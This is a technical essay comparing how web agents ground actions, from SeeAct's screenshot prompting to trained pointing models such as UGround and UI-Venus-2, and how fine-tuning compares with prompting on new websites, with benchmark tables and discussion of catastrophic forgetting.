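WebGPT, ReAct and Reflexion all gave the model web pages as text. SeeAct, which appeared in January 2024, instead gave screenshots to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Zheng and colleagues argued that designers make websites for people to look at, so the rendered page shows what a user needs, while the code behind it is long and noisy. In their example, a page's HTML takes about 129 times as many tokens as its image. The code can also lack important information, such as what a photograph shows.

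That example is more extreme than most. In the training part of their dataset, pages average 128,827 tokens as HTML and 4,240 as images, a ratio of about 30 to 1. Text agents also rarely read the raw code, and a compact text version of the page takes a manageable number of tokens. Those in the SeeAct experiments received only the 50 elements that a small model ranked as most relevant. In a later test by Enomoto and colleagues, the input averaged 6,720 tokens per step with an accessibility tree, and adding a screenshot raised it by about 700.

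### Describing an action, then grounding it

SeeAct defines an action as a triplet (e, o, v), where e is the page element, o the operation and v any value the operation needs. When the agent clicks the "Find Your Truck" button on a truck-rental site, e is the button, o is a click and v is empty. When it enters a date, e is the date field, o is typing and v is the date.

A screenshot doesn't show the identifiers that a browser uses for elements, so GPT-4V cannot name the element e directly. SeeAct therefore works in two stages. In the first, the model receives the task, the screenshot and a list of its earlier actions. Following the prompt, it identifies the page, reviews those actions, checks the page's state and describes the next action in words. This description is much like a ReAct thought, except that the model reasons about a picture. In the second stage, the scaffold converts the description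 into a triplet. Simple text processing recovers the operation and the value, but finding the element is hard.

Zheng and colleagues tried three automatic ways of finding the target element. In one, the model states the element's text and type, such as "Find Your Truck" and "BUTTON", and a program searches the page's code for a match. This fails when an element has no text, or when its label belongs to a neighbouring element in the code.

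Another method presents the candidates as a multiple-choice question. The scaffold takes the 50 top-ranked elements, lists them in groups of up to 17 with their HTML text, and prompts the model to choose the intended element or "none". The model also receives the screenshot. The main difficulty is distinguishing identical elements, because a page may have several "Schedule" buttons with the same code, and the model tends to pick the first one that fits.

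In the remaining method, the scaffold draws a red box around each candidate on the screenshot and puts a number at the box's lower left corner, and the model answers with a number. This closely resembles set-of-mark prompting, which had worked well on photographs of objects and scenes.

For comparison, a person read the model's description and identified the action it described, a method Zheng and colleagues call the oracle. The table gives the step success rate of each method on 30 tasks of each kind.

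| How SeeAct finds the element | New tasks on familiar websites | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text and type | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Numbered boxes | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Choosing from a text list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person (oracle) | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

The text list worked about twice as well as the numbered boxes. So although SeeAct made the case for vision, its best automatic version still relied on HTML to identify which element to act on.

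### Why the numbered boxes failed

Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps in which GPT-4V had described the right action but chosen the wrong box. In 54% of them, the target had no box or label. The model should have answered "NA", but it reported a box that wasn't there and made up a number for it. In the other 46%, it found the right box but linked it to the wrong label, often that of a neighbouring element.

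The invented labels arose partly because the scaffold marked only the ranking model's candidates, which could leave the right element unlabeled. An answer of "NA" would at least have signaled the need to look elsewhere, whereas an invented number sends the click to the wrong place. Mix-ups can happen because web pages pack many small elements together, so a number may sit almost as close to the next box as to its own.

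The style of the labels made some difference, but no style performed nearly as well as the text list. In a separate test, numbers at the lower left gave a step success rate of 24.3%, numbers at the bottom centre gave 21.8%, and single letters gave 17.2% or 19.7%, depending on their position.

### What the oracle shows

The oracle result means that GPT-4V often planned the right action when the scaffold could not ground it in the page. On familiar websites, grounding with the text list led to about 63% as many successful steps as grounding by a person (39.1% against 61.9%). On new websites, it led to only half as many.

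But the same figures show that planning was far from solved. On familiar websites, SeeAct with the text list failed on about 61 of every 100 steps. About 38 of those would have failed even with a person doing the grounding, so better grounding could have fixed only the other 23. Some of the 38 were probably not mistakes, because the test accepts only the recorded action and there are often several ways to reach the same goal on a website. On live websites, where any route counts, the oracle version still failed on about half of its tasks.

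The oracle is also not a usable system, because a person has to carry out every step. Someone who knows the task can guess which of two search buttons a vague description refers to, but a program may not be able to. I therefore think the 62% is a generous estimate of what GPT-4V could have achieved with better grounding.

### Training a model to point

A model can avoid lists and boxes by giving its target's screen coordinates. Given a screenshot and the words "the Find Your Truck button", it writes a pair of numbers, and the scaffold clicks there. Zheng and colleagues tried CogAgent, a model trained to do this, without fine-tuning it on their dataset. It got 17.6% of steps right on familiar websites, compared with 40.2% for SeeAct with the text list on the full test set.

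Later in 2024, much of the same group replaced SeeAct's second stage with a model that was better at locating elements on the page. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 or GPT-4o describe the next action from the screenshot, then passed the description to UGround, a separate model with 7 billion weights that returns coordinates. The agent needs no HTML or accessibility tree. They argue that accessibility trees are unreliable because they depend on website owners to label elements properly. They cite a survey of a million home pages in which 95.9% had accessibility errors, such as missing labels on form fields.

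To train a pointer, developers need many screenshots with descriptions of elements and their locations. The web is an easy source because a browser can report exactly where it has drawn each element. Gou and colleagues used rules and language models to write the descriptions from each element's HTML attributes, appearance and position. A description can refer to an element by its appearance, position or function, so one heart-shaped button could be a "hollow heart button", the "button below the Pokémon shirt" or the button to "favor the Pokémon shirt". The full dataset covers 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots, and about 90% of the elements come from this automatic process. By contrast, people had to demonstrate every task in Mind2Web.

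Gou and colleagues tested UGround on ScreenSpot, a set of 1,272 instructions for phones, desktop computers and websites. An answer is correct if the point the model picks falls inside the target element. GPT-4o was correct on 18.3% of the instructions and UGround on 73.3%. The difference was greatest for text elements on websites, where GPT-4o scored 12.2% and UGround 80.4%. A later UGround of about the same size, trained on the same data but from a newer base model, reached 86.3% overall.

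GPT-4o and UGround worked best together. UGround's accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 73.3% to 81.4% when GPT-4o first turned each instruction into a description of the target. ScreenSpot's instructions mostly state a purpose, such as "close", which GPT-4o could convert into a description of the X in the corner. The large prompted model was better at interpreting the instruction but far worse than the small trained model at locating the target.

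UGround learned by imitation to output the centre of each element. This training penalises a click near the edge of a button, even though it works just as well. Reinforcement learning can reward any point inside the element. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) reports substantial gains from adding reinforcement learning to imitation, in line with earlier work on grounding.

### UI-Venus-2

Ant Group's Venus Team describes a more recent approach in its *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). UI-Venus-2 comes in versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters, both based on Alibaba's open Qwen models. A single model both plans the action and gives its coordinates.

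The team creates grounding data by generating working web interfaces from written scenarios and rendering them in a browser. A program then tests nine points on each candidate element to confirm that it is visible, inside the window and uncovered. The data also includes instructions that cannot be carried out on the screen shown. These examples address the error GPT-4V made with the numbered boxes, when it reported seeing a target that had no box.

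Training has three stages. The model first learns from a large collection of trajectories. Reinforcement learning then produces separate specialists for grounding, CAPTCHAs, phones, websites and desktop computers. In the last stage, a single student model learns from all of them. The student attempts a step, and the relevant specialist, acting as its teacher, assesses every token the student wrote. The training signal for token yₜ is

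Âₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, z\*, y₍<t₎) − log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where π_T is the teacher, π_θ the student, x the task and screen, and y₍<t₎ the tokens before yₜ. The hint z\* gives the correct type of action, such as a click, and only the teacher sees it. The signal is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student did, so training makes that token more probable.

Most of a response is reasoning, but only the short action at the end affects the website. The team therefore adjusts the training signal to the type of error. If the student clicked in the wrong place, the team focuses training on the action, including its coordinates. If it scrolled when it should have clicked, they correct the type of action and ignore the details of the scroll, which are irrelevant to where to click.

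### What the 2026 grounding tests show

ScreenSpot no longer separates the best models because it has become too easy for them. According to *GlassGround* (2026), later tests cover small targets in professional software and more complex instructions, and recent ones cover changes in layout and wording. The table compares the larger UI-Venus-2 model with its base model, Qwen3.6-27B.

| Test | What makes it hard | Qwen3.6-27B | UI-Venus-2-27B |
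|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Small targets in professional software | 65.2% | 74.1% |
| VenusBench-GD | Reasoning and impossible instructions | 67.7% | 80.1% |
| OSWorld-G-R | Complex desktop tasks | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| UI-Vision | Varied and difficult layouts | 58.3% | 66.9% |

The specialised training added between 2 and 12 points. But the starting model was already far better at locating screen elements than GPT-4o was in 2024, even though these tests are harder than the original ScreenSpot. Qwen 3.7 Plus, another general-purpose model, scores 68.0% on UI-Vision, slightly above UI-Venus-2. Much of the improvement since SeeAct has therefore come from training general-purpose models, and developers who prompt these models today benefit from it without having to do the training themselves.

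These scores still overstate how reliable the models are. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) took 390 steps from Mind2Web and described each target in two ways. A direct instruction names the element ("click the Submit button"), and a relational one gives its position ("click the button above Email"). They tested three 7-billion-parameter models built on the same base model. The figures below for direct instructions are approximate, calculated from the reported averages.

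| Model | Further training on screens | Direct | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 87% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Imitation and preference training | 91% | 35.0% |
| GTA1 | The same, then reinforcement learning | 93% | 65.8% |

UI-TARS-1.5 did better than the base model when the instruction named the target, but worse when given only the target's position. It may have become better at matching words to elements but worse at understanding the layout. GTA1, a further-trained version of UI-TARS-1.5, did much better on relational instructions, perhaps because its reward depended on where the click landed. Its training data was also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

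Displaying the page at 70% zoom, as many users do, lowered accuracy by another 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues then tried to fix these weaknesses with a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. They used up to 25,000 examples with altered styles, text sizes and zoom levels, but average performance got worse.

An agent can avoid many relational instructions by naming its target, but not when a page has five identical "Schedule" buttons, a case where SeeAct's text list also failed. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tests 19 models on 994 instructions that depend on relations such as left and right, containment and order in a list. No model scored above 32%. Depending on the model, between 60% and 92% of answers fell on neither of the two elements the instruction was meant to distinguish, so confusion between left and right explains only part of the failure.

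### Has the bottleneck gone?

For visible elements with clear names, training has mostly solved the problem that limited SeeAct, but current models still have trouble with small targets and with elements that differ only in position.

Prompting has contributed too. *GUI-Lens* (2026) improves the pointing of general-purpose models without training them, by cropping the screenshot to a smaller region at each stage. *MHVF* (2026) checks several possible locations before choosing one. Like best-of-n sampling, these methods use more computation for each action and depend on a model that can already recognise the target.

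Numbered boxes also work much better with a newer model. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* lists GPT-5 with set-of-mark prompting at 90.6% on an updated version of WebVoyager, close to UI-Venus-2-27B's 93.4%. WebVoyager scores whole tasks, so this result doesn't measure GPT-5's grounding accuracy, but an agent that kept inventing labels would be very unlikely to score so high. This suggests that the weakness in 2024 was probably due more to GPT-4V than to the boxes.

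Researchers disagree about what limits agents now. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shlomov and colleagues, who found that planning was only 86% accurate even with perfect grounding and identified it as the main bottleneck. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from tests of three small commercial models on live websites. GPT-5 nano's plans left out only about 4% of the steps in human plans, and most of the problems came in carrying out the model's plans.

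Part of this disagreement comes from how each group separates planning from execution. Aghzal and colleagues count the whole sequence of clicks needed to reach a subgoal, such as filtering products by price, as execution. SeeAct would count deciding which menu to open as planning, because the model has to describe that action before the scaffold can ground it. The agents Aghzal and colleagues tested also read pages as text, so poor visual perception cannot explain their failures, and better grounding would have helped them very little.

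### The case for text

An agent that reads a numbered accessibility tree, as in WebArena, can select an element by its number instead of pointing to it on the screen. Text is also easier to use in simulated training environments. *WebWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a page will respond to an action, represents pages as text partly because image generators tend to blur or invent small text on a screen.

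SeeAct provided only weak evidence that vision helps. With the text list, GPT-4V beat text-only GPT-4 by 6 to 12 points in step success, but the two agents used different models and prompts. Among the smaller models that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned, one that received the screenshot as well as text scored 47.0% on familiar websites, while one that read only text scored 53.5%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the image component of the model given screenshots was poor at fine detail.

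Newer experiments give the same model different versions of the page. Enomoto and colleagues used 330 workplace tasks, such as filtering lists and ordering equipment, on one business platform. Yuan and colleagues compared the page's code alone with the code plus a screenshot, using 934 tasks on websites that language models had built for the purpose.

| Model | Tasks | Accessibility tree | Tree and screenshot | Page code | Code and screenshot |
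|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Workplace | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | Workplace | 55.8% | 59.7% | 73.3% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | WebForge | – | – | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | WebForge | – | – | 51.2% | 67.1% |

On the workplace tasks, screenshots helped a little and full HTML helped much more, although HTML took more than eight times as many tokens as the tree. At least for strong models, this result goes against SeeAct's argument that page code is too noisy. The noise still lowered weaker models' scores. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% with the tree to 27.6% with HTML.

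The HTML in this test also included layout information, such as which elements lie on top of others. With it, the agents clicked overlapping elements less often. Strong models may therefore have got some of the information in a screenshot from the HTML. Enomoto and colleagues did not test HTML and screenshots together, and their agents always chose elements by identifier, so the experiment could not show whether vision helps agents point to the right place on a page.

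The benefit of screenshots on WebForge partly reflects its tasks, many of which Yuan and colleagues deliberately made visually difficult. On the tasks with the simplest visuals, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 3 points lower without the screenshot, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 3 points higher. On those with the most complex visuals, both scored about 27 points lower without it. Whether an agent needs to see the page therefore depends heavily on what is on it. Text can adequately represent a form or a sortable list, but often not a chart or a product photograph.

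Neither experiment tested screenshots alone. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) did, using small open models on three websites rebuilt in six designs from different eras of the web. Qwen3-VL 8B completed 24.3% of the tasks with HTML and 0.6% with plain screenshots. Gemma 3 12B completed 15.3% and 8.8%. Adding numbered boxes to the screenshots helped Qwen3-VL, but its success rate then varied from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the design. With HTML, the rate stayed between 20.4% and 27.8%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its underlying structure.

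Those models were not specially trained to operate websites from images. UI-Venus-2-9B, which is about the same size and works from screenshots, completes 90.8% of the WebVoyager tasks. The benchmarks are too different to compare the scores directly, but a small model can work from images if its developers train it to. Without such training, text is the safer choice for a small model.

Screenshots are always available, which is an advantage with any model. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers websites, phones and desktop computers, uses screenshots alone in its main results because many applications don't provide a clean description of their interface. Websites do better, but not consistently. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field that takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few in the accessibility tree. It also reports that many sites have incomplete trees, so developers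 combine the tree with screenshots.

Adding screenshots does not always increase token use. On the easiest WebForge tasks, Gemini 3 Pro took an average of 12.2 actions with screenshots and 16.8 without. It also used slightly fewer input tokens in total (133,000 with screenshots and 144,000 without), because taking fewer actions saved more tokens than the images added. On the hardest tasks, screenshots raised the total from 875,000 to about 1,036,000 tokens, and success rose from 34.8% to 58.0%.

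## Which wins in direct comparisons: model size and unfamiliar websites

Many comparisons between prompted and trained agents, including ReAct's on WebShop, change the model and the method at once. To separate their effects, researchers have to prompt and train the same model, or at least test each method at several model sizes. In the experiments that come close to this, training does better when the test resembles the training data. On unfamiliar websites, the results are mixed and depend on how many websites the training covered and how good the model was before training.

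### Small models learn to search

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM at three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) on the HotpotQA questions. They compared four methods: answering directly, chain of thought (reasoning without search), Act (search without reasoning) and ReAct (both).

Prompted ReAct performed worst of the four methods on models with 8 and 62 billion parameters. The models had to learn both how to search and how to reason about the results from six worked examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues think this was too much for these smaller models.

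The ReAct paper then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in the right answer, and did the same for the other three methods. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8B model beat every prompting method on the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat every prompting method on the 540B model, so on this task fine-tuning helped more than making the model about eight times larger.

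ReAct had produced the training data, so the only human demonstrations needed were those in the prompt. At the prompted 540B model's 27.4% accuracy, collecting 3,000 successes would take about 11,000 attempts and a program to check the answers.

Models fine-tuned on direct answers or chain of thought did much worse than those fine-tuned on Act or ReAct. For example, if a training question is about the birthplace of a novel's author, a model trained on the answer alone learns at most one fact, which doesn't help with a test question about another novel. The ReAct trajectory trains the model to search for the novel, read the author's name, search for the author and read the birthplace, which works for any novel that Wikipedia covers.

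Training on answers can also teach a model to invent facts. If the model doesn't know a person's birthplace, training still makes it more likely to state one without seeing a source. Some of the recorded reasoning was probably false too, because chain of thought sometimes reached the right answer through invented facts, and a filter that checks only the final answer would keep those attempts.

The training and test questions came from the same dataset and were answered with the same search tool, so the experiment measures transfer to new questions but not to new websites. Yao and colleagues also did not fine-tune the 540B model, so it's unclear how much training would have added at that size. They suggested that fine-tuning on more human-written data might be a better way to improve ReAct than prompting, partly because complex tasks can require more demonstrations than fit in a prompt.

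### New websites in Mind2Web

Zheng and colleagues compared SeeAct on familiar and unfamiliar websites with FLAN-T5-XL, a Google language model with about 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on 1,009 Mind2Web tasks from 73 websites. The test had 177 new tasks from familiar websites, 142 tasks from ten new websites, and 694 tasks from domains absent from the training data. The table gives step success rates. GPT-4's rates come from only 30 tasks of each kind.

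| Model | Method | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | Fine-tuned | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4V (SeeAct, text list) | Prompted | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4, text only | Prompted | 32.3% | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| Gemini Pro Vision (SeeAct) | Prompted | 19.6% | 15.4% | 18.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (SeeAct) | Prompted | 8.1% | 7.5% | 8.5% |

The fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-4V in all three settings, but its lead shrank from 13.3 points on familiar websites to 8.7 on new websites and 2.1 in new domains, where the difference could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompting large models generalises better to unseen websites, while fine-tuning keeps an edge on familiar ones. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that the fine-tuned model's performance fell more than GPT-4V's on unfamiliar websites.

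GPT-4V's scores can help to estimate how much of FLAN-T5-XL's drop came from unfamiliarity. Zheng and colleagues had not trained GPT-4V on any of the websites, so its drop roughly measures how much harder the other tests were. On new websites, GPT-4V fell by 7.8 points and FLAN-T5-XL by 12.4, which leaves about 4.6 points for unfamiliarity. In new domains, the drops were 3.4 and 14.6 points, which leaves about 11.2. So the trained model did fairly well on a new shopping site if it had been trained on other shopping sites, and less well on a new kind of site.

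These figures are probably underestimates. Both agents chose from elements shortlisted by the same small ranking model, which learned from the training websites and may also do worse on new ones. Any such loss affects both agents, so comparing them doesn't show it. The figure for new websites also comes from only ten sites.

The stronger claim for prompting depends on SeeAct's oracle version, in which a person carried out the actions the model described. This version led FLAN-T5-XL by 23.9 points on new websites and 23.2 in new domains. Zheng and colleagues in effect predicted that prompting would win once grounding improved. Grounding later improved, but mostly because developers trained models to do it.

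The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of method from the effect of model size. OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's size, but it is almost certainly many times larger than FLAN-T5-XL, and nobody prompted FLAN-T5-XL or fine-tuned GPT-4V. The closest model in the table to a small prompted one is LLaVA-1.5, an open model that got about 8% of steps right. Fine-tuning made a small model competitive, while prompting worked only with a very capable model.

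Zheng and colleagues also make a cost argument that doesn't depend on these scores. They favour prompting for an agent that has to work on any website, because demonstrations are expensive and there are far too many websites to collect them for each one. For an agent that works on one website, they consider fine-tuning competitive.

### The ranking reverses on live websites

Zheng and colleagues then ran the agents on live websites, with a person watching to prevent harmful actions and judge the outcome. They used 90 tasks from the three test sets, updated dates where needed, and replaced tasks that website changes had made impossible. The table compares the share of tasks completed live with the offline results, where a task counts only if every step, or all but one, matches the recording.

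| Agent | Offline, every step right | Offline, one error allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct, text list | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, oracle | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The fine-tuned model matched the recordings better than SeeAct with the text list, but it completed only 8 tasks, compared with 34 for SeeAct. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. The four-task difference between FLAN-T5-XL and text-only GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

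If prompting were the main reason for SeeAct's success, text-only GPT-4 should have done nearly as well, because it was also a large prompted model. SeeAct also had screenshots, a newer model and a different prompt. The reversal is therefore good evidence for SeeAct as a whole, but weak evidence that prompting beats fine-tuning.

A model can match recorded steps better and still finish fewer tasks because the offline test accepts only one route. To find a cheap rental truck, a person might use the search form, a menu of vehicle types or a page of special offers. If the demonstrator used the form, an agent that opens the menu is marked wrong. A model trained on demonstrations learns the demonstrators' habits as well as how to do the task. Both raise its offline score, but only knowing how to do the task helps it on a live website.

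The oracle got about 62% of steps right, and a typical task takes about seven steps. If the steps were independent, it would complete 0.62⁷ ≈ 3.5% of tasks. It actually completed 13.3% offline, because its errors clustered. On live websites it completed 51.1%, which would require getting about 91% of steps right under the same assumption (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52). Many of the 38% of steps marked wrong must therefore have been harmless, because they followed another valid route or because the agent could recover from them.

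On a live website, unlike in the offline test, a trained model also has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. A wrong click leads to a page that a successful demonstrator would probably never have visited, so the training data has no example of what to do there. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this distribution shift and notes that it can make errors compound.

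A worst case gives an idea of the scale. Suppose an agent errs with probability ε on any page that a demonstrator would have reached, and that after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. An error on the first of T steps spoils T steps, an error on the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.1 and seven steps, that is 2.8 wrong steps, compared with 0.7 for an agent that recovered immediately. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4V noticed that a phone number on the page was in the wrong format and proposed a correction. They don't report how often GPT-4V recovered from errors.

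Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024), found the same mismatch when fine-tuning a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it to imitate successful attempts by two larger models on WorkArena, a set of workplace tasks on one business platform. They compared several learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model's weights. The rate that led to the least accurate predictions of the larger models' actions also produced the best agent on new versions of familiar tasks.

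On unfamiliar tasks, one of the fine-tuned models did best after 5,120 training examples and then got much worse. By 10,240 examples it had stopped writing out its reasoning and completed only one task, probably by coincidence. In every attempt at a task that involved changing the current user, it began by clicking element "a324", which was the example action in its prompt. Its predictions of the larger models' actions had not deteriorated in the same way, so a developer who tracked only those predictions would have missed the failure.

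Caccia and colleagues blame both distribution shift and the loss of reasoning skills during fine-tuning. Their best training set, which contained only attempts with written reasoning, raised success by nearly 15 points over the original model and by almost 5 over the next best set.

### Does training on some websites help on others?

Later experiments compare the same model before and after training, which removes the effect of size. *Weasel* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on AgentTrek, a collection of trajectories generated from web tutorials, and tested them on benchmarks not used in training. The table gives success rates for two models of similar size from successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen family.

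| Model | Training | WebArena-Lite | WebArena | MiniWoB | WorkArena, basic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 5.5% | 5.2% | 41.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All 52,000 steps | 10.9% | 8.7% | 44.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 selected steps | 14.5% | 9.5% | 48.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 16.4% | 18.0% | 61.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | All 52,000 steps | 17.7% | 18.2% | 59.4% | 33.3% |
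| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 selected steps | 21.2% | 19.2% | 61.9% | 38.8% |

Fine-tuning on all the data improved the older model on all four benchmarks but barely helped the newer one, Qwen3, which got slightly worse on two of them. Even without fine-tuning, Qwen3 beat every version of the older model. Much of what a weak model could learn from AgentTrek, such as how to format actions and read an accessibility tree, was probably already part of Qwen3's general training.

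Choosing the data more carefully helped both models. From each trajectory, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues select a small set of steps J that maximises

Σ Φ(j) + λ Σ D(i, j),

where Φ(j) measures how closely the page at step j relates to the goal, D(i, j) measures how much two selected steps differ, and λ sets the balance between the two. The relevance term removes detours, and the difference term stops the selection from filling up with near-identical pages. For Qwen3, they also replaced the recorded reasoning with reasoning that Qwen3 wrote itself to explain the recorded action. The gains for Qwen3 are still small. On WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks, the rise from 16.4% to 21.2% is eight tasks.

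Training on more imitation data can also lower success. In another version, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues cut each training page down to the area around the correct element. Qwen3's success on the basic WorkArena tasks fell from 35.2% to 15.5% after training on all 52,000 shortened steps, but only to 33.9% after training on a random 10,000 of them.

*NNetNav* (2024) compares the websites used for training rather than training methods. It describes three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on WebArena's self-hosted sites, one on live sites and one on both.

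| Training websites | WebArena | WebVoyager (live sites) |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 16.3% | 28.1% |
| Live sites | 9.5% | 35.2% |
| Both | 14.9% | 34.1% |

Training on one kind of site and testing on the other lowered scores by about seven points in either direction, while training on both kept most of the benefit of training on each alone. The obvious way to improve transfer is therefore to train on more kinds of websites.

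*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) assembled 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites and trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that works from screenshots. Training raised the model's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website that the training set excluded. Prompted GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 of these tasks, but it used a prompt written for the Qwen model and numbered boxes instead of coordinates, so a better scaffold might have raised its score.

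The method was a simple form of reinforcement learning that used only the attempts a language model judged successful. It skipped any action that left the screen unchanged, because the untrained model often got stuck repeating a useless click. The prompt also made the agent keep notes on what it had found. Avoiding useless clicks and keeping notes help on any website, which may be why the training transferred so well.

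To test whether breadth helps, Bai and colleagues removed half of the subdomains from the training set. The best success rate fell from 34.5% to 31.0% with all other settings unchanged. About 150,000 tasks remained and the agent made only about 36,000 attempts, so repeated tasks don't explain the drop. Training only on easy tasks, which covered many websites, gave a 36.9% success rate, higher than a mixture weighted towards harder tasks. The largest single gain, from 38.2% to 42.9%, came from allowing fewer steps per attempt during training, so breadth accounts for only part of the improvement.

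The experiment's results are somewhat optimistic for two reasons. Bai and colleagues report each training run's highest score on the test set, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The same kind of judge scored the agent in training and in the test, so the agent may have learned partly to satisfy the judge. The test websites were new, but most of their subject areas were not, so this experiment resembles Mind2Web's test on new websites more than its test on new domains.

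When training covers only one environment, much less carries over to others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The 7B model improved by an average of 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in the other four. For the 3B model, the averages were 51 and 3.3, so the larger model did not transfer meaningfully better.

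Individual results varied widely around the averages. The 7B model scored 28.6 on WebShop before training and 47.1 after training on SearchQA, a question-answering task with a search engine. The untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole instruction into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. After training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, the WebShop score fell to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to rely on the list, which WebShop doesn't provide. Transfer therefore depends on whether the habits learned in training also work in the new environment.

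Harder tasks were a much smaller obstacle than a new environment. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the 7B model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A benchmark that tests new tasks on the websites used in training can therefore make an agent look far more general than it is.

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) also distinguish new versions of familiar tasks from entirely new ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a 70B model and then switched to reinforcement learning, testing 1,370 combinations of settings. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. On MiniWoB++, a set of short browser tasks, the combination was the only approach that improved success by more than 30% on both kinds of test. It also matched the best result from imitation with 55% of the computing power. Switching early, but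 not at the very start, worked best, which fits the finding that long imitation can make an agent worse.

### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage skills and knowledge that the new examples don't exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This matters for web agents because many tasks require general knowledge. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the agent needed the airport code for Los Cabos, SJD, which GPT-4V supplied. They suggest that small models have less knowledge to begin with and may lose some of it in fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

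*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-8B-Base after fine-tuning on several collections of tool-use trajectories. Most collections improved its scores on reasoning tests, including school mathematics. Every collection lowered its scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on a test of common-sense knowledge. Learning to use tools therefore seems to have made the model lose some of its knowledge, though an agent that can search may be able to look up part of it.

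Narrow training can cause much larger losses. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes Goedel-Prover-V2, a model fine-tuned on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy at calling software tools fell from 89.4% to nearly zero. However, training on examples of tool use within formal mathematics restored tool use in general, so the skill had not disappeared from the weights. This forgetting resembles the collapse that Caccia and colleagues saw, in which the model stopped using reasoning skills it had shown earlier.

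There is a mathematical reason to expect imitation to disturb a model more than reinforcement learning does. Jiang and colleagues write the update for imitating a recorded response y\* in the form of a reinforcement-learning update:

∇ log π_θ(y\* | x) = E[ (1{y = y\*} / π_θ(y | x)) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ].

The average E is over responses y that the model would write to the prompt x, and 1{y = y\*} equals 1 if y is the recorded response and 0 otherwise. The fraction acts as the reward. It is zero unless y is an exact copy of y\*, and the reward for that copy grows as the model becomes less likely to write it. If the model would have written y\* once in a thousand attempts, imitation pushes it towards y\* a thousand times harder than reinforcement learning with a reward of 1. Imitation therefore changes the model most where the demonstrations are least like its own writing, while reinforcement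 learning mainly adjusts the balance among things the model already does.

Several results fit this account. Qwen3 completed 17.0% of WebArena-Lite when Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues trained it on their selected steps with the original reasoning, written by another model, and 21.2% when the reasoning was in its own words. Xi and colleagues found little forgetting when they trained an agent by reinforcement learning in one environment after another. An agent trained on WebShop scored 86.5 there, and 86.3 after further training on a crafting game. But longer sequences of environments caused noticeable forgetting on SearchQA and the household game ALFWorld.

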